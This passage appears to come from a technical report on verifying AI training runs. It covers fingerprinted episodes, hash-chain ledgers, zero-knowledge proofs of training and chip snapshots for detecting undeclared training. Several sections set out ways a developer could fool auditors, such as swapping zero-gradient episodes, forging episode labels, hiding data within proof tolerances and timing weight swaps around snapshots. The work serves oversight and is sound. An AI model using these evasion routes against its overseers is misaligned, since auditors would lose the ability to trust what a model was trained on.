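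Prime Intellect used TOPLOC when training INTELLECT-2. Over two weeks, outside contributors generated responses on their own computers, and Prime Intellect checked a random selection before training on them. Producing the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%, and the checks usually took less than a minute.

Jaghouar and colleagues added tests for ways a contributor might save money. They rejected a response if it stopped where the model's probability of stopping was 10% or less. They also checked the probabilities of the chosen tokens, which form two clusters instead of one if a smaller model wrote the text.

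To stop contributors from picking easy tasks, the program chose tasks using a seed calculated from the contributor's address, the training step and the number of responses already submitted. Anyone could calculate this seed in advance, so a developer that could create addresses freely would only need to find one that gave it the tasks it wanted. The record above uses public random values for this reason.

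Miahi and Belilovsky describe a similar system called grail, in which outside computers also generate the episodes. Its fingerprints are based on the 32 largest values at each token and take 4 bytes per token, half as much as TOPLOC's. Miahi and Belilovsky say these fingerprints prevent anyone from submitting episodes from an outdated version of the model. Successive versions are nearly identical, so an auditor would want to see error rates for neighbouring versions before relying on this claim.

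In both systems, the model's owner checks outside workers, which is the reverse of an audit. The owner has the weights and all the episodes, controls the training computers, and has no reason to deceive itself. The workers mostly have an incentive to cut costs, and a worker caught cheating loses money and its place in the project. In an audit, the developer under suspicion owns the training computers and could feed them unchecked episodes. Fingerprints are useful to an auditor only if the developer hands over the weights and episodes and the auditor confirms that the approved episodes produced the update.

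### A ledger of every step

In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) built a complete log of small-scale reinforcement learning, separate from Liu and Sharma's system. Liu trained eight small networks, each from a different random seed, on each of two standard tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart and swinging up a two-part arm. The program added an entry to a hash chain for every action and its result, and for every weight update. The update entries also contained hashes of the weights before and after the update.

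To verify the log, a second program restarts the environment from the recorded seed, feeds it the policy's recorded actions, and checks that every resulting state and reward matches the log exactly. It does not regenerate the actions. One run on the pole exercise produced about 98,000 steps.

An early version of the ledger gave different hashes to identical training runs, because the hashes covered a counter and a label that had no effect on training. Liu then limited the hashes to information that affects the update. An auditor would have to specify exactly which fields a developer should hash, or two accurate records of the same training might not match.

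Liu acknowledges that the checks don't show the logger was honest during training, and that replaying the environment can't recover the policy's earlier weights, the optimiser's internal state or the gradients. A dishonest developer could log harmless episodes from the real environment alongside hashes of checkpoints trained on something else. The episodes would replay perfectly and the checkpoints would match their hashes. An auditor would have to recompute the updates to discover that the episodes hadn't produced those checkpoints.

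The exercises were also unusually easy to replay, because each environment is a short program that always gives the same response to the same action. A learned world model is a large neural network and would need fixed-order arithmetic to pass such an exact test. Liu hasn't tested replay on different hardware, even for these simple environments.

### Episodes that contribute nothing to the update

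Some episodes go through the training program without moving the weights. INTELLECT-2 used a common method called GRPO, which generates a group of responses to the same task and scores each one relative to the group's average. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every relative score is zero, and the group contributes no gradient from its rewards. For a policy that succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that this happens in a group of 16 is

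$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that all rewards in a group are equal is 44%, and nearly all of these groups consist entirely of failures. If it succeeds 99% of the time, the chance is 85%. A program may include small extra terms in the loss, for example to keep the policy close to an earlier version, and these could still change the weights a little when the rewards are equal. INTELLECT-2's program discarded groups with equal rewards and generated more.

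If a developer keeps such groups in its batches and uses no extra terms, even exact replay can't verify what the groups contained. Suppose the agent fails at the same break-in ten times, and the developer replaces these episodes in the record with ten failed password resets of the same length. Both groups contribute exactly zero to the update, so the replayed weights match to the last bit. It is trivial here to find different data with exactly the same effect, which Suliman and colleagues conjectured may be infeasible. To catch the swap, the auditor has to check generation as well as training, because the password resets wouldn't follow from the round's seed and list of tasks.

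The false record would matter even though the failed break-ins did not change the weights. The auditor wants to know what the agent practised, and ten failed attempts show that the developer gave the agent that task.

Liu's experiments include a different case of data without a direct effect, in a variant where the program derived rules from an agent's earlier behaviour and then forced the agent to follow them. Whenever a rule applied, the agent had only one permitted action, with a probability of 1. Training adjusts the policy through the logarithm of the action's probability. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so these steps contributed nothing to the policy's objective. They made up between 36.7% and 74.4% of the training steps.

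These steps still influenced what the agents learned. A forced action affects what situation comes next, and the rewards that follow count towards the scores of earlier, free choices. Compared with unrestricted training, forcing actions improved some agents on the pole exercise and made others much worse, with one agent's score falling from 500 to 96.

A developer could log how much each episode contributed to the gradient, and an auditor could check those figures by replaying updates. This log would show more than a list of the episodes used, but it wouldn't measure their influence on the finished agent. Even retraining without an episode measures that influence less clearly here than with a fixed dataset, because leaving out one episode changes the next policy, which then generates different episodes, and so on to the end of the run. The two runs would share almost no data after that point.

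### Reusing old episodes

Many programs train on episodes from earlier policies. INTELLECT-2 used responses from weights at least two rounds old, because sending new weights to all the contributors took 14 minutes on average. In a smaller experiment, Jaghouar and colleagues found that a delay of up to four steps did not reduce the rewards. The grail system keeps a *replay buffer*, a store of episodes from several periods. It gives priority to recent episodes and eventually deletes older ones.

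The round-by-round record can handle this if the developer lists the round and number of every episode in each batch, with an inclusion proof linking the episode to that round's published root. The auditor then checks the episode using the policy from its original round. The developer has to log that policy's version deliberately, because the training program may not need it. INTELLECT-2's training program, for example, recalculated the probabilities with its current weights, regardless of which version had produced the responses.

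A replay buffer also lets the developer influence training by reusing some episodes more than others. The developer could train the agent on a single break-in episode a thousand times, and a list of distinct episodes would show it only once, so the number of episodes listed would be a poor measure of how much the agent practised each skill. To prevent this, the developer has to record every use of an episode, and the program has to draw from the buffer according to a declared rule and a public seed.

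### A world model that learns alongside the agent

In the running example, the world model stays fixed, so one commitment covers the whole run. If the world model is trained alongside the policy, as in DreamerV3, the developer has to commit to each new version, and each episode needs a label identifying the versions of the policy and world model that produced it.

The world model's updates need checking too. Between rounds 400 and 401, the developer could secretly train the world model on recordings of real break-ins, then publish the new version's hash as usual. The policy's later episodes would still follow correctly from the declared policy, world model and seed. An auditor would discover the secret training only by replaying that update and finding that the declared data didn't produce the published weights. If both networks update once per round, the running example has 20,000 updates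 to sample from instead of 10,000.

The record wouldn't include the secret recordings, but it might show their effects. If the world model began generating servers with realistic weaknesses, the auditor could find those servers in the committed episodes.

If the world model is a language model, like the Qwen Team's simulator, an auditor could use TOPLOC or the seeded token test on its responses as well as on the policy's actions. World models that work with images or internal lists of numbers would need a different test, because Ong and colleagues tried TOPLOC only on models that generate text.

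### Tools that the developer doesn't control

An agent may also practise with a live search engine, a website or another company's software. An auditor cannot recreate their responses from a seed, because these systems may have changed since, so the developer has to log the responses.

Huang and Huang (2025), in *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs*, propose keeping a bundle of evidence for each new skill an agent acquires, including the tools' outputs and the versions of the checking program and environment. They would keep only a hash of any large output, but a training record needs the full text so that an auditor can read the episode back or replay the update. Their small prototype replaces live tools with ones that always give the same output for the same input.

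If the log contains a tool's full response, an auditor can check that the policy would have acted as recorded after receiving it. But the developer could have invented the response. An ordinary encrypted web connection doesn't prove otherwise, because it doesn't give the developer a signed copy of the response to show an auditor. The company that runs the tool could sign each response, or an independent party could relay the traffic and keep its own log. Either would have to cooperate during training.

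Episodes from a learned world model are easier to verify than episodes from the real internet, because an auditor can run the world model again but can't get last year's results from a search engine.

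## Zero-knowledge proofs of training: proving without revealing

Every check on training so far requires the auditor to see the developer's weights and data, or to trust a program on the developer's computer. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the auditor that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, would avoid both. In principle, a developer could prove that its committed episodes produced its model without revealing any of them. Researchers have built such proofs for small networks and for small adjustments to large ones. Proving the full training of a large language model still takes far too much computation, and if the model trained on generated experience, the developer must also prove how that experience was generated.

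### How a proof can hide its subject

Suppose the developer has a secret number, 7. It computes 2⁷ = 128, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder, 13. Now it wants to show that it knows the secret number that produced 13.

1. The developer picks a random number, say 4, and sends the remainder of 2⁴, which is 16.
2. The auditor picks a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. The developer computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. The remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so it takes away 22 and replies with 3.
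4. The auditor checks that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder. Both leave 8.

The random 4 masks the 7, so the reply tells the auditor nothing about the secret. (With numbers this small the auditor could find the 7 by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.)

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, list the properties that a proof about a model needs.

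- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and the developer is honest, the auditor accepts.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, the auditor accepts only with a tiny probability. In the toy exchange, someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare a good reply to only one of the 11 challenges, and so gets away with it one time in 11. Real systems have vastly more challenges.
- *Zero knowledge*: the auditor learns only that the statement is true. The usual test is whether the auditor could have written the whole exchange alone. Here it could, by choosing the challenge and the reply first and then working out the 16 that makes them fit.
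- *Succinctness*: the proof is short and quick to check compared with the computation it covers.

The developer can also produce a proof without a live auditor by hashing its own earlier messages to get the challenge. It can't control the hash's output, so the challenge is still unpredictable.

### The statement about training

For training, the developer publishes commitments to its dataset, its starting weights and its final weights, along with the update program $U$. The program includes the rule that picks each batch. The developer then proves that it knows a dataset $D$ and weights $w_0, \dots, w_T$ such that

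$$\mathrm{Com}(D) = c_D,\quad \mathrm{Com}(w_0) = c_0,\quad \mathrm{Com}(w_T) = c_T,\quad w_{t+1} = U(w_t, B_t)\ \text{for all } t < T$$

Here $\mathrm{Com}$ is the commitment function, $c_D$, $c_0$ and $c_T$ are the published values, and $B_t$ is the batch that the rule picks from $D$ at step $t$. In plain words, running the declared algorithm on the committed data produces the committed weights.

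The proof covers every update between the starting and final weights, not just a sample, so it shows both where the final weights came from and that no data used in between went undeclared. If the equations are exact, an undeclared batch anywhere in the run would make one of them false.

### One update as a list of equations

To prove an update, the developer first rewrites the update program as a list of simple equations, called *constraints*, that hold only if the program did every operation correctly. For example, a model with one weight, $w = 3$, predicts $y$ as $w \times x$. It trains on the example $x = 2$, $y = 10$, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of ¼.

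1. The prediction is $p = w \times x$, or 6.
2. The error is $e = p - y$, or −4.
3. The gradient is $g = e \times x$, or −8.
4. The new weight $w'$ must satisfy $4 \times (w - w') = g$, so it is 5.

If the developer claims a new weight of 6, the left side of the last equation is −12 and the proof fails. The equation uses multiplication because division is harder to express.

Proof systems do all this in a *finite field*, where the only numbers are the remainders after division by a large prime. With the prime 97, for example, −4 becomes 93, and 93 × 2 = 186, which leaves a remainder of 89, the number that stands for −8.

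Real weights have fractional parts. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) handles these as most such systems do, by multiplying every number by a fixed scale and rounding it to a whole number. With a scale of 100, the product of 1.50 and 2.25 becomes 150 × 225 = 33,750, which must then be divided by 100 and rounded down to 337. The developer proves this rounding with another equation, 33,750 = 100 × 337 + 50, and a proof that the 50 lies between 0 and 99. For functions that are awkward to build from additions and multiplications, the developer proves that each input and output appear together in a public table.

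The constraints for a full update also cover the optimiser's internal state and the choice of data. For each item in the batch, the developer proves that it knows an inclusion proof leading to the dataset's published Merkle root, without having to reveal the item or its position.

An update of a large model involves so many multiplications that checking each one separately would be hopeless. Proof systems rely on random tests instead. Suppose the developer claims that

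$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The auditor picks a random column of numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying the second matrix by this column gives 17 and 23, and multiplying the first matrix by those gives 63 and 143. The claimed product times the original column gives the same result. If the developer had changed the 22 to 23, the first number would have been 65. For matrices with $n$ rows and columns, this test (Freivalds' algorithm) takes about $n^2$ multiplications instead of $n^3$. Many proof systems use a related method called *sum-check*, which reduces a claim about a whole table of numbers to a claim about one random point.

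These tests need exact arithmetic, but GPUs round after almost every operation. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) points out that the two sides of Freivalds' test add numbers in different orders, so with rounding they disagree even when the product is the one the GPU computed. Earlier systems therefore prove the computation for a whole-number version of the model, which differs slightly from the computation that ran on the GPUs.

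A developer can deal with the mismatch by doing the training itself in whole numbers or by accepting a margin of error. Akgül and colleagues do both to some extent. Their proof accepts an update if every weight is within a stated distance of the right value, to allow for approximations. As with replay, the effect of undeclared data might be small enough to fall within that distance.

### Ten thousand proofs in one

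*Recursive composition* merges the proofs for the running example's 10,000 updates into one, so the auditor doesn't have to check each separately. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the developer can write the check as constraints and prove that it carried it out. The developer first combines the proofs for updates 1 and 2 into a new proof that both are valid, that both updates use the same dataset and settings, and that update 2 starts with the weights update 1 produced. It does the same for updates 3 and 4, and so on, then keeps merging the resulting proofs in pairs. After 14 rounds, one proof covers the whole run, and it is about as large as a proof for a single update.

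Some systems instead *fold* sets of constraints together by multiplying one set by a random number and adding it to the next, then prove only the combined set at the end. If any of the original sets was false, the combined set will almost certainly be false too.

Merging makes the auditor's work tiny, but the developer still has to prove every update.

### Systems that prove training steps

In 2023, Garg and colleagues published zero-knowledge proofs of training for logistic regression, a model with a single layer. Liang and colleagues call these the first practical proofs of this kind. They report that proving the training of a model with about a thousand weights took 10 minutes, plus about an hour to commit to the inputs, and that the proof was 350 megabytes.

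A year later, a system called Kaizen proved full training steps for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. Each step took 882 seconds to prove, but the proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to check. At that speed, proving 10,000 updates would take 102 days, and training an image classifier takes many more updates than that. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* that proving VGG-11's training step by step over 150 passes through the data would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. Another early system, zkDL, put the training of image networks with tens of millions of weights into a single set of constraints, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

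Researchers extended proofs of training to language models by proving much smaller updates. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes a model's existing weights and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer still has to prove that it ran the data through the frozen weights, but far fewer updates need proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that a system called VeriLoRA proved one LoRA update of a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds on a single data-centre GPU.

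Akgül and colleagues claim that their proofs cover whole LoRA runs. They report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update at 2,048 tokens, a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes and a check that takes less than a fifth of a second. These figures are their own and look optimistic next to other groups' results. An update in the running example covers 100 episodes of perhaps 10,000 tokens each, which is about 490 times as much text as in one of their updates. Even if their figures are right, proving all 10,000 updates at the same speed per token would keep the same equipment busy for 2.6 to 4.8 years. A developer could finish sooner by spreading the work over many machines, but would have to pay for all of them.

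### Proofs about something other than training

Several newer systems avoid this cost by proving a different statement, although their names and abstracts can make them sound like proofs of training.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) aims to link a model to an approved dataset. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of the dataset that includes its Merkle root. The developer fine-tunes a model, subtracts the old weights from the new ones, and multiplies the differences by a list of pseudo-random numbers derived partly from its commitment to the signed description. The developer then proves that the signature is valid and that it did both calculations correctly. The whole proof takes less than a second.

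Namazi and colleagues say this gives statistical assurance that the model could not have reached its state without the approved data. But none of the constraints in their construction reproduces the fine-tuning, so the proof attaches a valid signature to a set of weights without showing that the signed data produced them. If the weight differences are 2 and −1 and the pseudo-random numbers are 3 and 5, the sum is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 5 = 1, whatever data produced the differences. A developer that holds a signed hospital dataset could apparently train on something else and compute the sum in the same way.

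Liang and colleagues state that they prove only a property of the finished model. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the average loss, and a range of acceptable values. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adapt the model to them. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves the result without revealing the weights.

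The proof covers a single run through the model, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long training took. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate a proving time of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion weights. Committing to the smaller models takes a few more minutes, but only once per model, and their proofs are 17 to 20 megabytes. These times are sums of separate measurements on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, not timings of complete proofs.

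An auditor could use proofs of a model's loss to look for traces of particular training. Liang and colleagues cite a model whose loss on unseen biomedical text fell from 1.32 to 0.99 after further training on such text, a difference their proofs can easily detect. A surprisingly low loss on transcripts of break-ins would be a reason to investigate. The low loss wouldn't show which episodes the agent practised on, and a backdoor that responds to an unknown trigger could leave the loss unchanged. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificates as guarantees about where a model came from.

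Tan and colleagues also prove a property of the finished model, but theirs depends on the training data. They change the weights in a series of small random steps and measure how sharply the loss on the training data rises. In their tests, it rose more sharply for models that had memorised their data or contained backdoors than for sound ones. The proof takes about 89 minutes for VGG-11, and they estimate that proving its training would take about 80,000 times as long.

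| Source or system | Model | What it proves | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression, 1,000 weights | Training | 10 minutes in all | 350 MB |
| Kaizen, 2024 | Image classifier, 10.1 million weights | Training steps | 882 s per step | 1.63 MB |
| zkDL | Image networks, tens of millions of weights | Training steps | – | – |
| VeriLoRA, 2026 | Language model, 13 billion weights | One LoRA step | About 250 s | – |
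| Akgül and colleagues | Language model, LoRA updates only | Training steps, within a tolerance | 17–31 s per step | 4–6 MB for the run |
| Namazi and colleagues | Language model | A link to signed data | Under 1 s | – |
| Liang and colleagues | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion weights | Loss of the final weights on chosen text | 41–59 s | 17–20 MB |
| Tan and colleagues | Image classifier | Stability of the final weights | 89 minutes | – |

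### A design for the largest models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have designed a proof of training for models with hundreds of billions of weights. It is meant to prove training done in the GPUs' own rounded arithmetic while slowing that training by only a few percent, but nobody has built it. The design covers *dense pre-training*, the first and longest phase of training a language model, for models that use all their weights on every token. Their worked example is Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights in 126 layers.

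The design saves effort by proving only small, randomly chosen parts of the run. The developer must commit to everything before it knows which parts will be chosen.

1. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that covers a private description of the training step, the dataset's Merkle root and the Merkle root of the starting weights. The auditor picks random items from the dataset, and the developer proves one complete update on them. This ties the private description to a computation that really ran.
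2. At every update, the GPUs hash six intermediate results from each layer into Merkle trees. The developer publishes the roots in a hash chain.
3. The auditor attaches devices called *network taps* to the cables between the developer's machines. The taps passively copy and hash the traffic.
4. The developer keeps the weights from recent updates. A hundred copies take up 81 terabytes, which is modest for a company that trains models of this size.
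5. After signing the chain so that it can't change, the auditor picks an update, an intermediate result and some random entries in it.
6. The developer reruns that part of the update and feeds the relevant numbers into a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, software that proves it ran a given program correctly. The program here is a public checker. It confirms that the numbers lie under the published roots and that each chosen entry follows from its inputs, including the GPU's rounding.

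The auditor sees the proof and the roots, but not the data, the weights or the model's internal structure.

The taps provide a record that the developer didn't make. Without them, the developer could invent a consistent set of roots for a training run that never took place. But the taps can't record traffic between GPUs inside one machine, and nobody has yet worked out how to reliably match the bytes on the cable to the numbers in the model. As a stopgap, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest network cards that sign their own records, which requires more trust in the manufacturer.

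#### What 4,605 samples can catch

One matrix multiplication in this model can produce 33.5 million entries, each a sum of 16,384 products. Checking them all would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints, so the auditor checks a random sample. The probability of missing an error follows the same formula as for replayed updates. If 1% of the entries are wrong, 4,605 random samples miss all of them with a probability of about $10^{-20}$. If 0.1% are wrong, the same confidence takes 46,052 samples. If only one of the 33.5 million entries is wrong, 4,605 samples would miss it more than 99.98% of the time.

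The figure of $10^{-20}$ also applies only to a result that the auditor examines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a budget of about 10,600 challenges for a run of 100,000 updates, and most of the challenges test one operation in one layer. The auditor would therefore probably never examine any given falsified update.

They are more confident about detecting large-scale cheating. If the developer trains on $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, and the auditor checks the inputs to $Q$ random updates, the chance of detection is $1-\alpha^{-Q}$. If the developer used twice the declared data, seven checks give a 99% chance of detection. If it used 10% extra, the same chance takes 49 checks. But if just one of the running example's 10,000 updates used undeclared episodes, the formula gives about 46,000 checks, which is more than the number of updates, so the auditor would have to check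 nearly every input. Even then, the developer could commit to the declared input but run the update on something else, which only a challenge to that update's computation would reveal.

#### Cost and readiness

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2% to 10% overhead to training. They have measured only the largest part, the slowdown from making the GPUs' arithmetic repeatable. It was 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. This is far less than the 5.2-fold slowdown that Donaghy and colleagues reported, probably because the design fixes the arithmetic for one type of chip and doesn't require different types to produce identical results. Developers often split each layer of larger models across several GPUs. In that case, the repeatable settings cut the speed of communication between GPUs by 64% to 89%, and the proposed remedy is custom software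 that doesn't exist yet.

Proving the full programme of challenges would cost about $326,000, a small fraction of a $100 million training budget. Proving one complete update would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. These estimates depend on how many constraints it takes to check one rounded multiplication and how fast a GPU can prove them, and neither number comes from a measurement of the proposed system.

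Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable prototype could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special-purpose chips. Because they list 13 open problems, the 36-month estimate seems best treated as a target. They say one of these problems, proving the backward pass in which a network calculates its gradients, could force a redesign.

### Has anyone proved the backward pass?

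Kaizen gave a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, for a model with 10.1 million weights. In their summary of the problem, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with at least a million weights, which is wrong if taken literally. Their own account of earlier work credits zkDL with proving backpropagation for tens of millions of weights and VeriLoRA with proving the backward pass of a LoRA update.

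The detailed version of the problem requires a *transformer*, the kind of network used in language models, with at least a million weights, and gradients that match the GPU's rounded results bit for bit. Kaizen and zkDL proved training for scaled whole-number versions of image networks, and VeriLoRA proved a whole-number version of a LoRA update. None of them meets these requirements, so the problem remains open despite their results.

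This difference matters to an auditor because if a developer trains on GPUs in the ordinary way and then proves a whole-number version, the proved weights will differ slightly from the ones the developer deployed. The gap may grow large over thousands of updates, as it did in Jia and colleagues' repeated runs. For the proof to cover the deployed model, the developer would have to deploy the weights from the proved run.

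### Proofs that tolerate rounding

A proof system that accepted small errors could make fast random tests usable again for rounded arithmetic. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is a step toward such a system. Earlier researchers had made the sum-check test work when both sides compute approximately. The paper extends this to whole computations made of layers of additions and multiplications, and adds a zero-knowledge version.

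The auditor sets a threshold $\Delta$, and the method determines a smaller one, $\Delta_0$. For a claimed output $y$ and an exact output $C(x)$, an honest developer always passes if $|y-C(x)| \le \Delta_0$, and any developer almost always fails if $|y-C(x)| > \Delta$. The method guarantees nothing for errors between the two thresholds. A dishonest developer could use the permitted error at each step to gradually shrink a large error in the output until it passes. Das and colleagues prevent this by working backwards from the last check to set the permitted errors, so that a large error in the output stays detectable throughout.

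This approximate method might eventually reduce the largest source of overhead in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, but it confirms only that a number is close to what perfect arithmetic would have given, whereas their checker confirms that the GPU's own sequence of roundings produced it. An auditor of training would again have to accept near matches, which could hide small amounts of undeclared data.

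The two thresholds may also be very far apart. In the proven bound, the number of digits an honest developer needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the computation. Updating a large model is a very deep computation, and GPUs often train with 16-bit numbers, which have few digits. Das and colleagues present a mathematical result and do not test it on a trained model.

### Adding the episodes to the proof

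For reinforcement learning, the statement about training needs a second equation, $B_t = G(w_t, E, s_t)$, which says that each batch came from the current policy, the declared environment and the round's seed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this as an open problem but list what a proof would have to include:

- commitments to the random seeds and the settings used to generate episodes
- a proof that each stored episode is the one that the policy and seed determine
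- a commitment to any earlier version of the model that training uses as a reference
- the reward rule or, if a trained network gives the rewards, a separate commitment and record for that network's training
- a check of any rule by which the program ignores part of an update, as the common method PPO does when a token's probability has changed too much

They recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed program can score the answers. Their list doesn't include a learned world model. By their reasoning about reward networks, the developer would have to prove both the world model's training and every response it gave.

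Liang and colleagues' timings allow a rough estimate of how long proofs of longer texts would take. Softmax, the operation that turns scores into proportions, takes 56% to 64% of the proving time for a 512-token text. The number of values it covers grows with the square of the text's length, so for an episode of 10,000 tokens, proving softmax alone would take about 2.4 to 4 hours on one GPU, for a model with only 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. A million such episodes would take about 2.4 to 4 million GPU-hours, not counting the world model.

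If the auditor picked 300 of the 10,000 updates at random, the developer would have to prove 30,000 episodes, which would take about 70,000 to 120,000 GPU-hours. A large company could afford that. But if one of the 10,000 updates is false, the sample has a 3% chance of including it.

Whole-number arithmetic causes more trouble for episodes than for updates. A whole-number copy of the policy would sometimes produce a different token from the GPU, as can happen when an episode is regenerated on another chip, so an honest episode would fail verification. The developer would have to generate its episodes with the whole-number policy or prove the GPU's exact arithmetic.

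### Who vouches for the dataset?

A commitment fixes a dataset but does not prove that the data is authentic. Tan and colleagues explicitly assume that the committed dataset is authentic, and exclude attacks in which the developer freely chooses or forges it. They say that earlier proofs of training make the same assumption. They argue that it is reasonable because outside authentication, a trusted source or further proofs can establish where the data came from.

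This works when someone other than the developer holds the original data. In Namazi and colleagues' system, the hospital signs its own records. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) considers a bank that suspects another company of training on stolen customer records. The bank commits to its records, and the company commits to its training data. The company then proves each training step, and an auditor can tell whether each training record is among the bank's without seeing any of the records. The method handles only simple models and takes up to 3 seconds and 80 kilobytes per step. It also assumes, without proof, that two commitments the company makes in different formats contain the same data.

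Proving where data came from doesn't prove that it is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can show that the report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining. People accept the report because they trust the website.

Generated episodes have no such website. The developer owns the policy, the world model and the computer they run on, so any signature on the episodes would be the developer's. Suppose the developer writes a million episodes by hand to teach an agent to break into servers under cover of routine maintenance, and labels them as output from its world model. It commits to them, trains on them and proves every update. The proof is sound because those episodes did produce those weights, but the label is false. Akgül and colleagues' system would also accept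 the false label, because it hashes each item together with its stated source and never checks the source.

Generated data has no outside source, so the developer has to provide a proof of generation instead. This proof rules out handwritten episodes, but the developer could still have built the world model to produce what it wanted, for example by training it on recordings of break-ins. A proof of the world model's training would rule that out only if the auditor had reason to believe the recordings were what the developer claimed. Unlike the episodes, recordings usually come from outside the developer, such as from a game company's servers or a customer's computers, and whoever made them could sign them.

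## Trusted hardware and compute accounting: detecting training left out of the record

A valid proof about a recorded training run doesn't cover training that the developer never recorded. Suppose the developer in the running example proves all 10,000 updates and the generation of every episode, then trains the finished agent for another 200 updates on stored recordings of break-ins and sells that version. Every proof would still be valid, so to discover the extra training, an auditor needs evidence that the developer doesn't produce alone, such as logs that the chips keep automatically, measurements of electricity use, or employees' testimony.

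### What "nothing else" has to cover

A developer that says its model learned from nothing else is making three narrower claims, and each needs its own check.

*The deployed weights are the last link of the chain.* An auditor can hash a copy of the deployed weights and compare the result with the last entry. But if people use the model over the internet, the developer could give the auditor one set of weights and run another for customers. TOPLOC's fingerprints could reveal that the developer is running a completely different model, but might miss slight further training. Developers often compress weights before deployment, which changes the hash, so the record has to include the compression as a final step that the auditor can repeat.

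*The starting weights have no hidden history.* The chain can't show any training that came before it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes one way a developer could exploit this, by reporting one long run as several short ones, each "initialised" where the previous one ended. Like Choi and colleagues, Shavit proposes requiring starting weights that the auditor can recalculate from a short seed. A 64-bit seed allows about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ starting points, and the chance that a trained network is among them is negligible. This requirement doesn't help with an agent that began as an existing language model.

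*No other training took place on the site.* This claim helps an auditor who replays only a sample of the updates between a model's seeded start and its deployed weights. That auditor can easily miss one false link, and the developer can use one false link to bring in the results of much more unrecorded training. If the auditor could verify every link, the claim would add nothing about that model, but it would still matter to anyone who wants to know what other models the developer has. As Shavit notes, a company could publish hashed transcripts of its large training runs and still have trained models that it didn't disclose.

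### Snapshots taken by the chips

Shavit's scheme for checking large training runs starts with the chips collecting evidence. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split its weights into pieces called *shards* and put one on each chip.

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software, or *firmware*, pauses the chip and copies the shard in its memory. The developer stores the copy, while its hash goes into memory that only the firmware can write to.
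2. For each hash, the developer reports a hashed training transcript that is supposed to explain it.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a registry of all the chips the developer owns. They check the serial numbers, look for physical tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. A computer that both sides trust replays parts of the transcript and checks that the training leads to the shard in the snapshot.

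Snapshots have to be taken at random times, because a developer that knew when the next one was due could swap in harmless weights beforehand. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so a shard that no declared run could have produced is strong evidence of undeclared training. The developer therefore has to keep transcripts of its small runs too, or snapshots of them will look like undeclared training.

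The number of chips to inspect depends on how many took part in the secret run. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the developer's chips takes part for $T$ days, and each chip saves $f$ snapshots a day on average. For a run that fits within one inspection period, Shavit's formula gives the number of inspections needed to catch it with probability $p$:

$$s = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left(1 - q\,(1-e^{-fT})\right)}$$

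If the developer secretly trains on 100 of its 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the 100 chips will hold at least one snapshot of the secret run. Inspecting 242 chips then gives a 90% chance of finding a snapshot. If the secret run used only ten chips, a 90% chance would take about 2,400 inspections. Short runs are even harder to catch. Five hours of secret training on 100 chips would leave about two snapshots in total, and 242 inspections would have only a 5% chance of finding either.

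Shavit designed the scheme for the largest runs. For a developer with 100,000 chips, 771 inspections a year would be enough to catch a run of about $10^{25}$ operations with 90% probability. Catching a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model, would take about 24,300 a year.

Shavit suggests that developers commit to their data before training starts, so they can't later invent a transcript to explain a snapshot, but sees no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning. The round-by-round record described earlier would largely solve this problem, because the developer would commit to each round without knowing when the next snapshot would come.

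Reinforcement learning changes few of the weights at each update, so a snapshot taken during a secret update could look almost identical to a declared policy. A comparison that allows small differences might miss the discrepancy. Exact replay would reveal it, provided the firmware takes its snapshots between updates rather than during one.

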